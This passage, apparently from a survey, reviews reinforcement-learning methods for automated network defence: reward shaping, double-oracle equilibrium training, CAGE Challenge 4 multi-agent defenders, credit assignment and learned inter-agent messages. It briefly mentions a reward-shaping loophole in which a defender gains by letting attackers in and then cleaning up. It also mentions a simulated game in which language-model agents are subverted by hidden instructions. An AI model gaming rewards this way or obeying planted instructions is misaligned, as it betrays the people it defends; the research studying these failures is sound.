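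Reward shaping adds an extra reward to guide the agent before the real one arrives, and it is easy to do badly. For example, if blue gets a bonus of 5 whenever it cleans a compromised machine, it may earn more by repeatedly letting red in and cleaning up than by keeping red out.

Potential-based shaping rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for better situations. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, as *APF+* (2025) sets it out, is

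$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential is 0 when the machine is clean and −5 when red controls it, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When red takes the machine, blue receives $0.9 \times (-5) - 0 = -4.5$. If blue cleans it on the next step, blue receives $0 - (-5) = 5$, which is worth 4.5 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode:

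$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential except the first appears twice, with opposite signs. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, and whichever policy was best is still best. (In episodes that end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the total also depends on where the episode stopped.)

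Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), they also suggested that the ideal potential is the return the best policy would get from each state. With that potential, the best action in any state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent does not need to look far ahead. Nobody has this function before training, and according to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers of large applications often build potentials by hand from what they know of the task. A double-oracle run provides another source of potentials, because each round produces critics that have learned to estimate returns against a similar opponent.

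The theorem applies directly to double oracle because red's mixture is fixed while blue trains, which makes each run an ordinary single-agent problem. But the theorem only concerns the best policy, and a run of limited length usually stops short of it. A helpful potential brings the trained policy closer to a true best response, while a misleading one can leave it further away.

The second change, which Palmer and colleagues call multiple response oracles, is to train policies with several algorithms against the same mixture instead of choosing one algorithm. Many open-source methods for training cyber defenders now exist, and any of them might fail against a particular opponent. With several methods, the strongest response is at least as good as the one a single method would have found, and the payoff table shows how all of them perform under the same conditions. However, the table is larger,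 with about 900 pairings after ten rounds if each side adds three policies per round, compared with about 100 if each side adds one.

*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster from a few months before the paper, reports results for BAE Systems' framework in two simulators. The framework pairs generations of blue and red agents and computes an equilibrium from their payoffs. The result is an ensemble of defenders, weighted by the probability of using each policy. Red searched for new attacks with PPO in one simulator and, in the other, with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from a population and varies them.

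| Simulator | Red's search method | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Exploitability here is how much red gains by switching from its current attacks to a newly trained response. The two simulators score on different scales, so the figures are comparable only within each row. If the first row uses the challenge's usual points, 39.52 is equivalent to nearly four impacts on the operational server.

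Red can always gain exactly zero by keeping its current mixture, so an exact calculation could never give −12.50. Apart from sampling error, that figure means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers red already had. Miles treats a figure of zero or below as the desired outcome, because red could not find a better attack. Blue may have become so good that there was no better attack to find, but the PPO run may instead have been too short or got stuck. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and the "132% reduction" on the poster partly measures the failure of red's training. It would help to start red's training from the strongest attacker already on its list, or to give several other algorithms the same task.

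In PrimAITE, the figure fell by 81% but stayed above zero. This fall is smaller but easier to accept, because the search found an attack slightly better than the current mixture.

### From ten servers to twenty thousand devices

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) had already applied double oracle with trained responses to a security game with ten servers. In moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing the configuration of its machines so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. In the game, the attacker probes a server to take control of it, and the chance of success rises with each probe, from about 5% on the first to about 39% on the tenth. The defender can reinstall a server, which wipes out the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven time steps.

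Eghtesad and colleagues started both lists with hand-written strategies and trained new ones with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. Training each response took 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, or half a million steps, compared with McDonald's 3 million steps per generation for the two sides together. Eghtesad and colleagues consider this amount of training viable and the framework effective at finding optimal policies. Their standard setting favours the defender, who sees every probe, though not whether it succeeded.

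*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) is a more detailed simulator. Its devices have operating systems, applications and user accounts, and its exploits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vulnerability database. The defender earns reward for the work the network completes. Resetting a device removes an intruder but also discards work and takes the device out of use for a while. The attacker loses reward for its actions and gains reward from the devices it holds. The two rewards do not sum to zero, which avoids the odd incentive for the attacker to provoke resets.

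They applied it to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has compromised American critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The equilibrium strategies of both sides tended to do better than simple heuristics. Those heuristics are a fairly weak baseline, but the result shows that the solver found useful strategies in a game much more complex than the one with ten independent servers.

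DOAR, the double-oracle algorithm for CyGym, trains an actor that proposes actions and a critic that scores them. Since any device can be a target, the number of candidate actions grows with the network. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the earlier work in CyGym as moderate in scale and blame exhaustive search over combinations of device actions for the limit. Their 2026 successor, MetaDOAR, first ranks the devices and then lets DOAR act only on the top $k$, where

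$$k = \max\{1,\ \alpha \lceil \log_{10} \max(10, M) \rceil\}.$$

$M$ is the number of devices and $\alpha$ is a setting. With $\alpha = 1$, the algorithm considers one device in a network of 10 and five in a network of 20,000. It also stores the critic's scores and reuses them for parts of the network that have not changed. MetaDOAR still ran at 20,000 devices, where the competing multi-agent methods either ran out of memory or took orders of magnitude longer to choose an action. It also obtained higher payoffs on large networks.

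Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if the shortlist never lowers the value of the agent's action by more than $\varepsilon_Q$, the total loss from any state is at most $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is a hundred times $\varepsilon_Q$, so small losses at each step can add up. The value of $\varepsilon_Q$ is also unknown. The ranking learns to predict reward from the devices it selected earlier, so it could keep overlooking a device whose importance shows up only after a long sequence of moves. Such omissions matter most on the attacking side, because MetaDOAR also shortlists devices for red, and an attacker restricted to a few devices may miss the path that would break the defence.

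### Paying for the payoff table

Each new policy has to play every policy on the other side's list many times before anyone can solve the next restricted game. With $n_D$ defender policies and $n_A$ attacker policies, the payoff table has $n_D n_A$ entries. Solving the game takes milliseconds, but filling the table requires many simulator runs. Lanier and colleagues try to reduce the amount of simulation needed in their September 2026 paper.

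One method simulates the payoffs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest with a group of small neural networks trained on every payoff measured so far. It prioritises pairings of policies that occur often in the estimated equilibrium and for which the networks' predictions differ. It also simulates some pairings chosen at random, because the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong for policies that were not in their training data.

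The justification is that many errors in the table are harmless. An older result holds that if no payoff is wrong by more than $\tau$, neither side can gain more than $2\tau$ by deviating from the computed equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues show that only errors against strategies in the opponent's mixture count. If the equilibrium mixes $s_D$ defenders and $s_A$ attackers, it is enough to simulate

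$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A$$

entries. In the three-server game above, each mixture uses two strategies out of three, so eight of the nine entries matter. The exception is "guard C" against "attack C", which neither side plays. Savings grow with the lists as long as the mixtures stay small. With 21 policies a side and mixtures of two, 80 of 441 entries are enough, but with mixtures of twelve the figure is 360.

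Two synthetic games with exactly those mixture sizes served as the main test. One of them was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. The lists grew from three to fourteen policies a side. The table gives the remaining exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range, averaged over sixteen runs:

| | New method | Random choice of pairings | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
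| Game with mixtures of two | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.036 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.082 | 0.293 | 0.045 |
| Simulated episodes for payoffs | 256 | 256 | 784 |

The new method cut the amount of simulation by two thirds. In the first game, this caused no measurable loss of quality. The new method did slightly better than the full table, but the difference could be chance. In Blotto, the full table was clearly better, as expected given that 360 entries were relevant.

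The security tests were smaller. In CyGym, each side had six policies, and the researchers supplied 25 of the 36 payoffs in advance. The method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating just one of the remaining eleven. It did equally well in a new game with seven policies a side, where the machines on the network are language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with hidden instructions. In Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated any payoffs tied. The exploitability figures for CyGym and the new game cover only the fixed lists of six or seven policies, so they show that the method solves a given payoff table with few simulations. No one trained a new attacker against the resulting defender, so its resistance to attacks outside the list is unknown.

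### Solving a game at every step

A double-oracle defender picks one policy at random from its mixture and plays it for the whole episode. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead randomises individual actions. Its critic takes both sides' observations and outputs a table of estimated returns for every pair of blue and red actions. A solver finds the equilibrium of that table, and each side's policy network learns to imitate its own half of the solution. The method doesn't keep a growing list of policies, so it doesn't have to play them all against one another.

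One theoretical difficulty is that the solver uses both sides' observations, but each policy acts only on its own side's. Blue may see the same alerts in two situations that call for different mixtures because red knows more in one than in the other. Blue's policy can then learn only something like an average of the two mixtures, which may not be an equilibrium strategy.

Xie and colleagues trained both sides for 1,000 epochs of 64 episodes in CAGE Challenge 2 and then tested blue against the scripted attacker B-line. Blue's final average score was about −5,663 over 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 4,350. Red disrupted the operational server about 107 times per episode.

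These are poor results. Even the weaker of the two plain single-policy entries to the challenge lost only about 30 points over 100 steps, so the Nash Q-Network defender lost nearly twenty times as much per step. The comparison is rough, because an early mistake can do damage for more steps in a long episode and Xie and colleagues used a modified version of the simulator. They present the rising number of successful impacts as evidence of blue's growing offensive effectiveness, although they define it as a count of red's successes.

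Even a good score against B-line would not have tested the main claim, which is about the worst-case attacker. Xie and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished defender, so the evidence that their policies are near an equilibrium comes from the algorithm's design.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Training can miss a best response without anyone noticing. The usual stopping rule, as in the alert-prioritisation game of *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), ends the loop when neither side's new policy improves on its current mixture. Suppose the loop for the two-server game starts with "guard B" against "attack B". The defender loses nothing, so it has no reason to change. The attacker's exact best response is to attack A, which gains 3. If the attacker's training run misses this, the loop stops as if neither side could improve, and returns a defender with an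 exploitability of 2.25.

When payoffs are accurate, measured exploitability is a lower bound on true exploitability, because the attacks that training can find are a subset of all attacks. A high value therefore proves that the defender is weak, but a low value shows only that the search did not find a strong attack within its budget. A low value is stronger evidence that the defender is robust if the search was long and varied, which is the best argument for using multiple response oracles.

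The guarantee is weaker in games that are not zero-sum. Lanier and colleagues write that no attacker strategy can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than the equilibrium's exploitability. In their general-sum games, this limits what the attacker gains by deviating but not what the defender loses. Suppose that if the attacker quietly copies data, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1, while if the attacker wipes the disks, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses 50. At equilibrium the attacker copies the data and exploitability is zero, but an intruder who enjoys destruction would wipe the disks, and the defender would still lose 50. CyGym's separate rewards are more realistic than a zero-sum game, but they make the result depend on guessing the attacker's motives correctly.

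A mixture also works only while the attacker cannot tell which policy is in use. In the two-server game, an attacker who can see which server has the guard gains 1 in three quarters of games and 3 in the rest. The average is 1.5, which is twice the equilibrium value and worse for the defender than always guarding A. In simulation, each episode ends after a fixed number of steps, and the defender then draws a policy again. But an intrusion into a real network may last for months, so someone would have to decide how often to redraw, and an attacker could use the time between draws to work out which policy it faces.

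Finally, the exploitability formula takes its maximum only over attacks that exist in the simulator, so more computation does not correct for attacks the simulator leaves out. If the designers of the two-server game forgot a third server worth 5, the equilibrium defender would never guard it. The defender's exploitability in the model would still be zero, but a real attacker would take 5 every time.

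CyGym partly addresses this problem by modelling zero-days, attacks through weaknesses that the defender does not yet know about. The attacker knows which exploits it holds, including any that are missing from the defender's list, while the defender knows only the probability distribution from which exploits are drawn. This prepares a defender for an unknown exploit against some version of some application. However, the designers still have to specify the distribution, and they describe an exploit by features such as the operating system and software it affects. An attack that these features cannot describe, such as one that tampers with the defender's own alerts, is not part of the game and so does not affect the equilibrium.

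## Teams of defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

The equilibrium methods above treat the defence as a single player. CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE 4) divides it among five agents that share one score, and returns to a scripted attacker. According to Rice and colleagues, the field currently uses CAGE 4 scores to decide which learned defender is better. In the competition itself, which closed in May 2024, the best learned team came fifth, behind four entries built on hand-written rules, according to the team's developers.

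### The task

The network belongs to a military base that coordinates drone patrols, and it has eight zones. The headquarters has three zones, for public access, administration and offices. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The eighth zone is a contractor's network that controls the drones. One blue agent guards all three headquarters zones, and the other four guard one zone each.

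Every episode has a new layout. Each zone gets between 1 and 6 servers and between 3 and 10 user machines, so the whole network has anywhere from 32 to 128 machines. An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three phases. In Phase 1 no mission has priority, in Phase 2A the mission in network A is under way, and in Phase 2B it is the turn of network B. The penalties change with the phase. Each cell below gives the points that the team loses per event in Phases 1, 2A and 2B:

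| Zone | User cannot work on own machine | User cannot reach a service | Red stops a service, or a user reaches a compromised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Contractor | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Restricted A | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| Operational A | 1, 10, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 10, 1 |
| Restricted B | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Operational B | 1, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 10 |

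The events with the largest penalties in Phase 1 are therefore in the contractor's network, where there is no blue agent and red always keeps a foothold.

Each phase also has its own rules about which zones should be able to communicate. When the mission in network A begins, that network's operational zone should be cut off from everything else, and its restricted zone should reach only the headquarters. The agents receive both the rules and the current state of the firewall, so an agent can help considerably just by changing the firewall to match the rules.

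Each defending agent receives limited information about the network. An agent that guards one zone receives 92 numbers per step, and the headquarters agent receives 210. These include only two bits for each machine, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. An agent learns about other agents' zones only through 8-bit messages from each of its four teammates, and the entrants decide what the bits mean.

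Each zone can have one red agent. The stock attacker tracks its progress on each machine and draws its next move from a fixed table of probabilities, which Rice and colleagues print. If it has scanned a machine and finished exploring that machine's subnet, it tries an exploit 75% of the time and checks for decoys 25% of the time. Once it has root access to the machine, it splits its moves evenly between stopping the operational service and degrading the machine, which makes the user's work fail more often. Blue's actions can change what red has access to, but the table stays fixed, so the task is a Dec-POMDP.

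A submission's score is its average total over 100 episodes, and the best possible score is zero. In the sample output that TTCP (2024) gave entrants, a placeholder agent averages −18,386.

### KEEP: one policy for a network of any size

The software supplied with the challenge represents zones with randomly varying numbers of machines as a fixed-length list of numbers, reserving 16 machine slots per zone and filling the unused ones with zeros. An ordinary neural network has separate weights for each slot, so it must learn separately for each of the 16 that a machine with an alert may need attention. Some slots are also rarely used. If every number of user machines from 3 to 10 is equally likely, the tenth user slot is occupied in only one episode out of eight.

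*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) gives the agent a graph of the network instead. Machines, files, open connections and subnets are all nodes. Edges join each file to the machine that holds it and each machine to its subnet. Each node has features, such as a machine's operating system or whether a connection leads to a decoy. If the Analyse action finds files on a machine, they appear as new nodes. Rice and colleagues call the resulting defender KEEP.

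A graph neural network then computes a vector for each node, called its embedding, by repeatedly mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. In the common type that KEEP uses, a graph convolutional network, one layer does this:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u\, d_v}} + b\Big).$$

$N(v)$ is the set containing node $v$ and its neighbours, $d_v$ is the size of that set, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, which are the same for every node, so they work for any number of nodes in any order.

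KEEP has two such layers, so information travels two links. A machine's embedding can therefore reflect the other machines in its subnet, which are two links away through the subnet node, but not a suspicious file on one of those machines, which is three links away. To add information about the rest of the network, KEEP also computes a summary of the whole graph, using a learned weighting of the machines, and attaches it to every embedding. The current mission phase is also included through this summary.

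One small network then reads each machine's embedding and gives four scores, for analysing the machine, placing a decoy on it, removing malicious processes and restoring it. Another combines the embeddings of two subnets and scores blocking or allowing traffic between them. If $s_i$ is the score of option $i$, the agent chooses that option with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A zone with 4 machines produces 16 machine scores and a zone with 16 machines produces 64, all from the same weights.

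King and colleagues trained five copies of this design independently with PPO, one for each blue agent. The agents' messages used two bits per subnet. The first indicates whether any machine there is compromised, and the second distinguishes a report of "no compromise" from no message. The headquarters agent has three subnets, so it uses six of its eight bits. After training, the agent with the largest subnet spent more of its time analysing machines, while the other four concentrated on enforcing the firewall rules.

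The best evidence that the graph helps comes from the simpler CAGE Challenge 2. King and colleagues trained defenders on its standard network and then shuffled the order of the machines. The graph design's scores changed by less than 2%, while a variant that used the same embeddings but read them in a fixed order fell to about −1,951, roughly the score of random actions. On the unshuffled network, the graph design did slightly worse than the challenge's winner, scoring −60.1 against −54.6 summed over six test settings. Even the graph design had difficulty when eight more user machines nearly doubled the attack surface.

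They also tested new attackers, made by giving the two standard scripts a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. The winner's selector misclassified the slower Meander as B-line and passed control to the wrong policy. In the worst case, its score became almost twenty times worse. King and colleagues' defender still performed well, but they tested the fixed-order variant, and an attacker that does nothing on about half its turns is a weak test. They report no test of this kind in CAGE 4.

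### H-MARL: separate policies for separate jobs

Each KEEP agent has to learn a single policy that decides when to investigate, clean up or change the firewall. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, instead train sub-policies for narrower tasks, such as investigating the network and recovering machines, and a master policy that chooses which of them acts. Suppose an alert appears on a file server. The master policy selects the investigation policy, which picks a machine to analyse. If the analysis finds malware, the master policy switches to the recovery policy, which decides how to clean the machine. Each sub-policy has fewer actions to choose from and meets a narrower range of situations than a single policy would.

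The master is a rule written from security knowledge in H-MARL Expert and is learned in H-MARL Meta. The expert version does better, with a published average of −129.53 over 100 episodes and a standard deviation of 44.60.

The likely reason is that the master's decision is easy to state but hard to learn. A person can write most of it in one line: recover if there is evidence of a compromise, and otherwise investigate. A learned master must find a similar rule from a penalty that arrives several steps later and also depends on what four other agents did. If it correctly chooses to investigate just as users in another zone lose access to a service, the team's penalty counts against the investigation. Such accidents average out over enough episodes, but until then the master makes poor choices and learns from misleading penalties.

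Learning the whole task at once should be harder still, because each level needs the other to be competent before it can learn much. If an untrained master calls the recovery policy when nothing is wrong, recovery looks useless, because restoring a healthy machine only stops somebody from working. If the recovery policy is untrained, a master that calls it at the right moment gets a poor result and learns not to. Training the sub-policies on their own tasks avoids this, and writing the master by hand removes the need to train it.

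The sub-policies in H-MARL Expert are learned, but these results suggest that learning works best in CAGE 4 after a person has decided what the jobs are and when each is needed. The disadvantage is that the expert's rule for choosing between sub-policies doesn't adapt. An attacker could raise false alarms to keep the defender busy with recovery. The sub-policies can be retrained fairly easily against a new opponent, but someone would have to notice that the master's rule was the weak point and rewrite it.

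### Rules beat learning in the competition

King and colleagues write that KEEP finished fifth overall and was the highest-scoring entry not based on heuristics. Its leaderboard score was −193.68. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place, less than the penalty for one user being unable to reach the contractor's services in Phase 1.

H-MARL Expert scored −129.53, about 64 points better than KEEP, but it is not in this ranking because Singh and colleagues published it five months after the competition closed. In 2025 the KEEP paper still described KEEP as the best non-heuristic policy in the environment, which can be true only if the hand-written master makes H-MARL Expert a heuristic defender. The two defenders differ in almost everything, not only in the use of a hierarchy, so the gap between their scores does not measure the benefit of a hierarchy. Rice and colleagues attribute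 most of the gap to a penalty for restoring machines that is missing from the rulebook's penalty tables.

Several features of CAGE 4 favour rule-based defenders. Every observation includes the right firewall settings. Ordinary users never touch decoys, so an alert from one is certain evidence of an attack. The attacker draws its moves from a table in the public code. Entrants also had only 80 days between the release of the challenge and the deadline, and the organisers could still change the simulator during the first 38. After a change, a learned team may have to train again from the beginning, while a person can revise a rule in an afternoon.

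In the organisers' results paper, Kiely and colleagues describe multi-agent learning as an attractive way round the poor scalability of single agents, but costly to develop. According to King and colleagues, the paper identifies the random layouts as the main obstacle for the other multi-agent learning entries, which could not adapt to them. This is plausible, and the shuffling experiment supports it. But it is not quite independent support for KEEP, because all three of KEEP's authors also co-wrote the results paper. It also cannot fully explain the ranking, since KEEP was designed for varying layouts and still lost to four sets of rules.

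The result fits the advice of Mavroudis and colleagues not to use machine learning where an expert can write down the right steps. But the rules may not defend a real network better, because their developers could tune them against the same stock attacker that the evaluation used. Hicks and colleagues warn that policies trained against simplistic or predictable attackers will be brittle. Rules tuned against an attacker that follows one table of probabilities have the same weakness.

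### Planning ahead, and other entrants from 2026

KEEP and H-MARL react to what they observe. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds look-ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Before each decision, the search starts from the current situation, simulates promising actions a few steps ahead, estimates how good the resulting situation is, and uses that estimate to update the rating of the starting action. After many repetitions, the agent picks the starting action with the best rating.

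There are far too many possible sequences to search evenly. With 64 machine actions in a full zone, a single agent has about 262,000 possible sequences of three moves. ACDZero uses graph embeddings, much as KEEP does, to suggest which actions to explore, and it trains a policy to imitate the results of the search. The paper reports that, across different network structures and attacker behaviours, ACDZero earns a better reward and is more robust than leading reinforcement learning baselines in CAGE 4.

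Planning seems well suited to a game in which Restore takes five steps and nobody can cancel it. But a planning agent has to predict what happens next, including what red will do. If it plans with a model of the stock attacker, a better search could make it rely more on that attacker's particular behaviour. It would also have little time to search, because the competition allowed three hours for 100 episodes, or about a fifth of a second per step for all five agents and the simulator together.

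Rice and colleagues list three other works from 2026 that use KEEP, H-MARL or both as baselines. One proposes a new hierarchical architecture, one presents a framework for generating attacks, and one tests defenders against language-model attackers. The papers on the new hierarchical architecture and on a tree-search agent each compare their own CAGE 4 score with a published one and attribute the difference to their method. Rice and colleagues object that none of the tables gives enough detail about the evaluation for the scores to be compared. For now, the claims that these newer defenders are better depend on their developers' own comparisons.

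### One penalty for five agents

The shared penalty is meant to discourage agents from protecting their own zones by disrupting others. If each agent were penalized only for losses in its own zone, the agent in restricted zone A could keep red out by blocking all traffic from the headquarters, which would disrupt the work of users there. With a shared score, the agent is penalized for that disruption too.

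Because the agents share a reward, each one also learns from events it did not cause. Suppose the headquarters agent needlessly restores a healthy server while the agent in operational zone B places a useful decoy. Users at headquarters lose five steps of work, the whole team's return falls, and training makes the decoy slightly less likely next time. Conversely, an agent that does nothing useful gets credit whenever its teammates have a good episode. Working out which agent deserves the reward or the blame is called the credit assignment problem.

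A simple calculation gives an idea of its size. Let the team's loss be the sum of the losses in the five agents' areas,

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5,$$

and suppose that these vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. An agent that could observe its own $r_i$ would estimate the effect of an action from data with variance $\sigma^2$. Since it observes $R$, the variance is $5\sigma^2$, and it needs about five times as many episodes for an equally precise estimate.

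The mission phases make this worse. If losses in operational zone A are ten times as large during Phase 2A, their variance rises to $100\sigma^2$ and the total variance to $104\sigma^2$. The agents elsewhere then need about 104 times as many episodes as they would with separate scores. Real losses are not independent, because an intruder spreads from zone to zone, and a good critic can predict and subtract part of the variation. Still, the agents in low-priority zones get the weakest signal about their own work when most of the points are being lost elsewhere.

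One remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened if agent $i$ had done nothing:

$$D_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_5) - R(a_1, \dots, \text{sleep}_i, \dots, a_5).$$

Losses that agent $i$ could not affect appear in both terms and cancel, while harm it does to other zones remains. Computing the difference requires a simulator that can replay the same situation with one action changed, separately for each of the five agents. Each replay must continue for a while after the change, because a decoy may not catch an attacker for fifty steps.

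A central critic is the more common remedy for the credit assignment problem, but when Singh and colleagues tried one in CAGE 4, it did worse. One possible explanation is that the critic has to handle up to 128 machines in a layout that changes every episode, which may be harder than assigning credit.

The more serious safety concern is that the shared score can hide a failure in one part of the network. For example, two teams could both average −190 if the first lost 38 points in each of the five agents' areas and the second lost 10 in each of four areas and 150 in the fifth. At one point per event, somebody in that fifth area would have been unable to work 150 times, and for the people there the defence would have failed. Yet both teams would have the same score on the leaderboard, which records only the mean reward.

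Training could even encourage the second pattern. During Phase 2A, one user unable to work in operational zone A carries the same penalty as ten in operational zone B. This is partly intended, since real commanders also protect the active mission first. But if red gains a foothold in zone B during Phase 2A, when penalties there are low, it can cause larger penalties once that zone's own mission starts. Because discounting gives those later penalties less weight, the agent may not do enough to prevent the foothold.

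The published results show that credit assignment is a practical difficulty. Singh and colleagues discuss it as one, and their central critic did not solve it. The claim that CAGE 4 teams conceal a badly defended subnet is still only an inference. King and colleagues report which actions each of KEEP's agents took but not the losses in each zone. Singh and colleagues go further than most by reporting how many machines stay clean and how accurately the defenders recover compromised ones, but they do not break these figures down by subnet either.

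The closest thing to a direct observation comes from King and colleagues' tests in CAGE Challenge 2. When they removed a server, a simpler version of their graph defender rarely protected the user subnet and concentrated on the enterprise subnet. This defender was a single agent, so a shared reward cannot have been the cause. They attribute the behaviour to the way it scored each machine without information about the rest of the network. The agents in CAGE 4 have a similar limitation, because they learn about other zones only through 8-bit messages.

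*Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2025) compares several multi-agent algorithms in CAGE 4 and examines the learned policies for gaps between their behaviour and practical defence. Checking for neglected zones would take little more work. Rice and colleagues already record which machines red actually controls at every step of their main KEEP runs, so researchers could count compromises in each zone. Replacing one trained agent at a time with one that does nothing would then show how much each agent contributes to the defence.

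## Defenders that learn roles and messages

King and colleagues decided in advance which zone each KEEP agent would guard and what each message bit would mean. Agents can also learn roles and message meanings during training. Two agents with the same abilities may take on different jobs, and agents with a spare channel may develop a code for it. Both have happened in simulated network defence. Learned roles and codes can improve a team's score, but they also make the team harder to check, because nobody wrote down who does what or what a message means.

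### A container and an eradicator on a ship

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024), part of the ARCD programme, introduces a simulator of the control system that runs a ship's machinery. A scripted attacker infects one machine, such as an operator's console, and tries to spread to the propulsion or chilled-water systems. Every infected machine can spread the infection on its own, so a defender that starts late soon faces more infections than it can handle.

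A defender can contain a machine, which stops the infection spreading from it but takes it out of service. The defender can then eradicate the infection and recover the machine, which puts it back in service. The defenders win if they clear every infected or contained machine within 50 steps, lose if the infection reaches a critical system, and draw otherwise.

All the experiments in the paper used two defenders, each with its own policy network. With a shared critic (MAPPO), the team reached a mean outcome of 1, the maximum, after 800,000 training steps. With separate critics (IPPO), it reached 0.966 after a million steps. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, so the IPPO team won between 93% and 97% of its episodes. Results also varied less between runs with the shared critic, but its advantage may not carry over to other tasks. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent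 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the two algorithms usually perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, and a central critic did worse when Singh and colleagues tried one in CAGE 4.

The team's results depended heavily on how many alerts got through:

| Chance that an alert gets through | Mean outcome | Episodes won | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9995 | At least 99.9% | 3.3 |
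| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 58–79% | 23.0 |
| 25% | 0.546 | 9–55% | 43.5 |

The third column gives ranges because a mean outcome does not distinguish wins from draws. Wilson and colleagues report a win rate of over 97.5% with 75% of alerts, which treats the mean outcome as a share of wins, but any win rate above 95% is still a strong result. The ARCD researchers found that the defenders could learn successful policies even when each action had only a 50% chance of working.

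The evidence that a team was necessary is weaker. According to the ARCD study, single agents rarely won an episode in this simulator. But in a later study, *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), Wilson, Holmes and colleagues trained a single PPO agent that won every episode when all alerts arrived and all actions worked.

They then added false alerts, delayed some real ones and made a quarter of actions fail. The single agent's mean reward fell to −2.79, below the −1.90 of a simple set of hand-written rules. It rose to 0.14 when they blocked pointless actions and raised the difficulty in stages during training. A single agent's success therefore depends heavily on how it is trained, but this study did not compare it with a team. Landolt and colleagues argue for teams mainly because of scale, and a ship's network small enough for one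 agent to defend is hardly a test of that argument.

One of the two defenders came to do mainly containment and the other mainly eradication, although both had the same actions and split the reward equally.

A small game shows how this can happen. Suppose the team earns 1 if one agent contains while the other eradicates, and 0 if both do the same thing. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 contain. The expected reward is

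$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

Write $x = p - \tfrac12$ and $y = q - \tfrac12$, and the reward becomes $\tfrac12 - 2xy$. If both agents repeatedly shift their probabilities a little in the direction that raises it, with step size $\eta$, then

$$x \leftarrow x - 2\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 2\eta x.$$

Each update multiplies the difference $x - y$ by $1 + 2\eta$. If agent 1 happens to contain slightly more often than agent 2 at the start, the gap grows until agent 1 always contains and agent 2 always eradicates. If agent 2 happens to contain more often, they take the opposite roles. Two agents that shared one policy network and had no identity numbers could not separate like this, because their $p$ and $q$ would be equal. They could earn at most 0.5 on average.

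The real simulator is more complicated, but the game suggests that roles can come from small random differences early in training. If so, a second training run could produce a team with the same score but with the roles reversed. An operator who replaced one agent with its counterpart from that run might end up with two agents that both do containment.

### How two agents learn a code

Agents that cannot see each other's part of the network may need to exchange messages. They could learn a code by trial and error from the team's reward alone, but the credit assignment problem makes this slow.

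Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the sender much more precise feedback. Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, adapted it to CybORG. Contractor's master's thesis of the same name (2024) describes the work more fully. The algorithm works like this:

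1. At each step, an agent's neural network takes in what the agent can see of its own subnet, the last message it received, its own last action and its identity number. The network also has a memory of earlier steps.
2. It outputs an estimated value for each defensive action and a number $m$, which is the message.
3. During training, a function squeezes $m$ into a number $\hat m$ between 0 and 1, which goes into the teammate's network at the next step.
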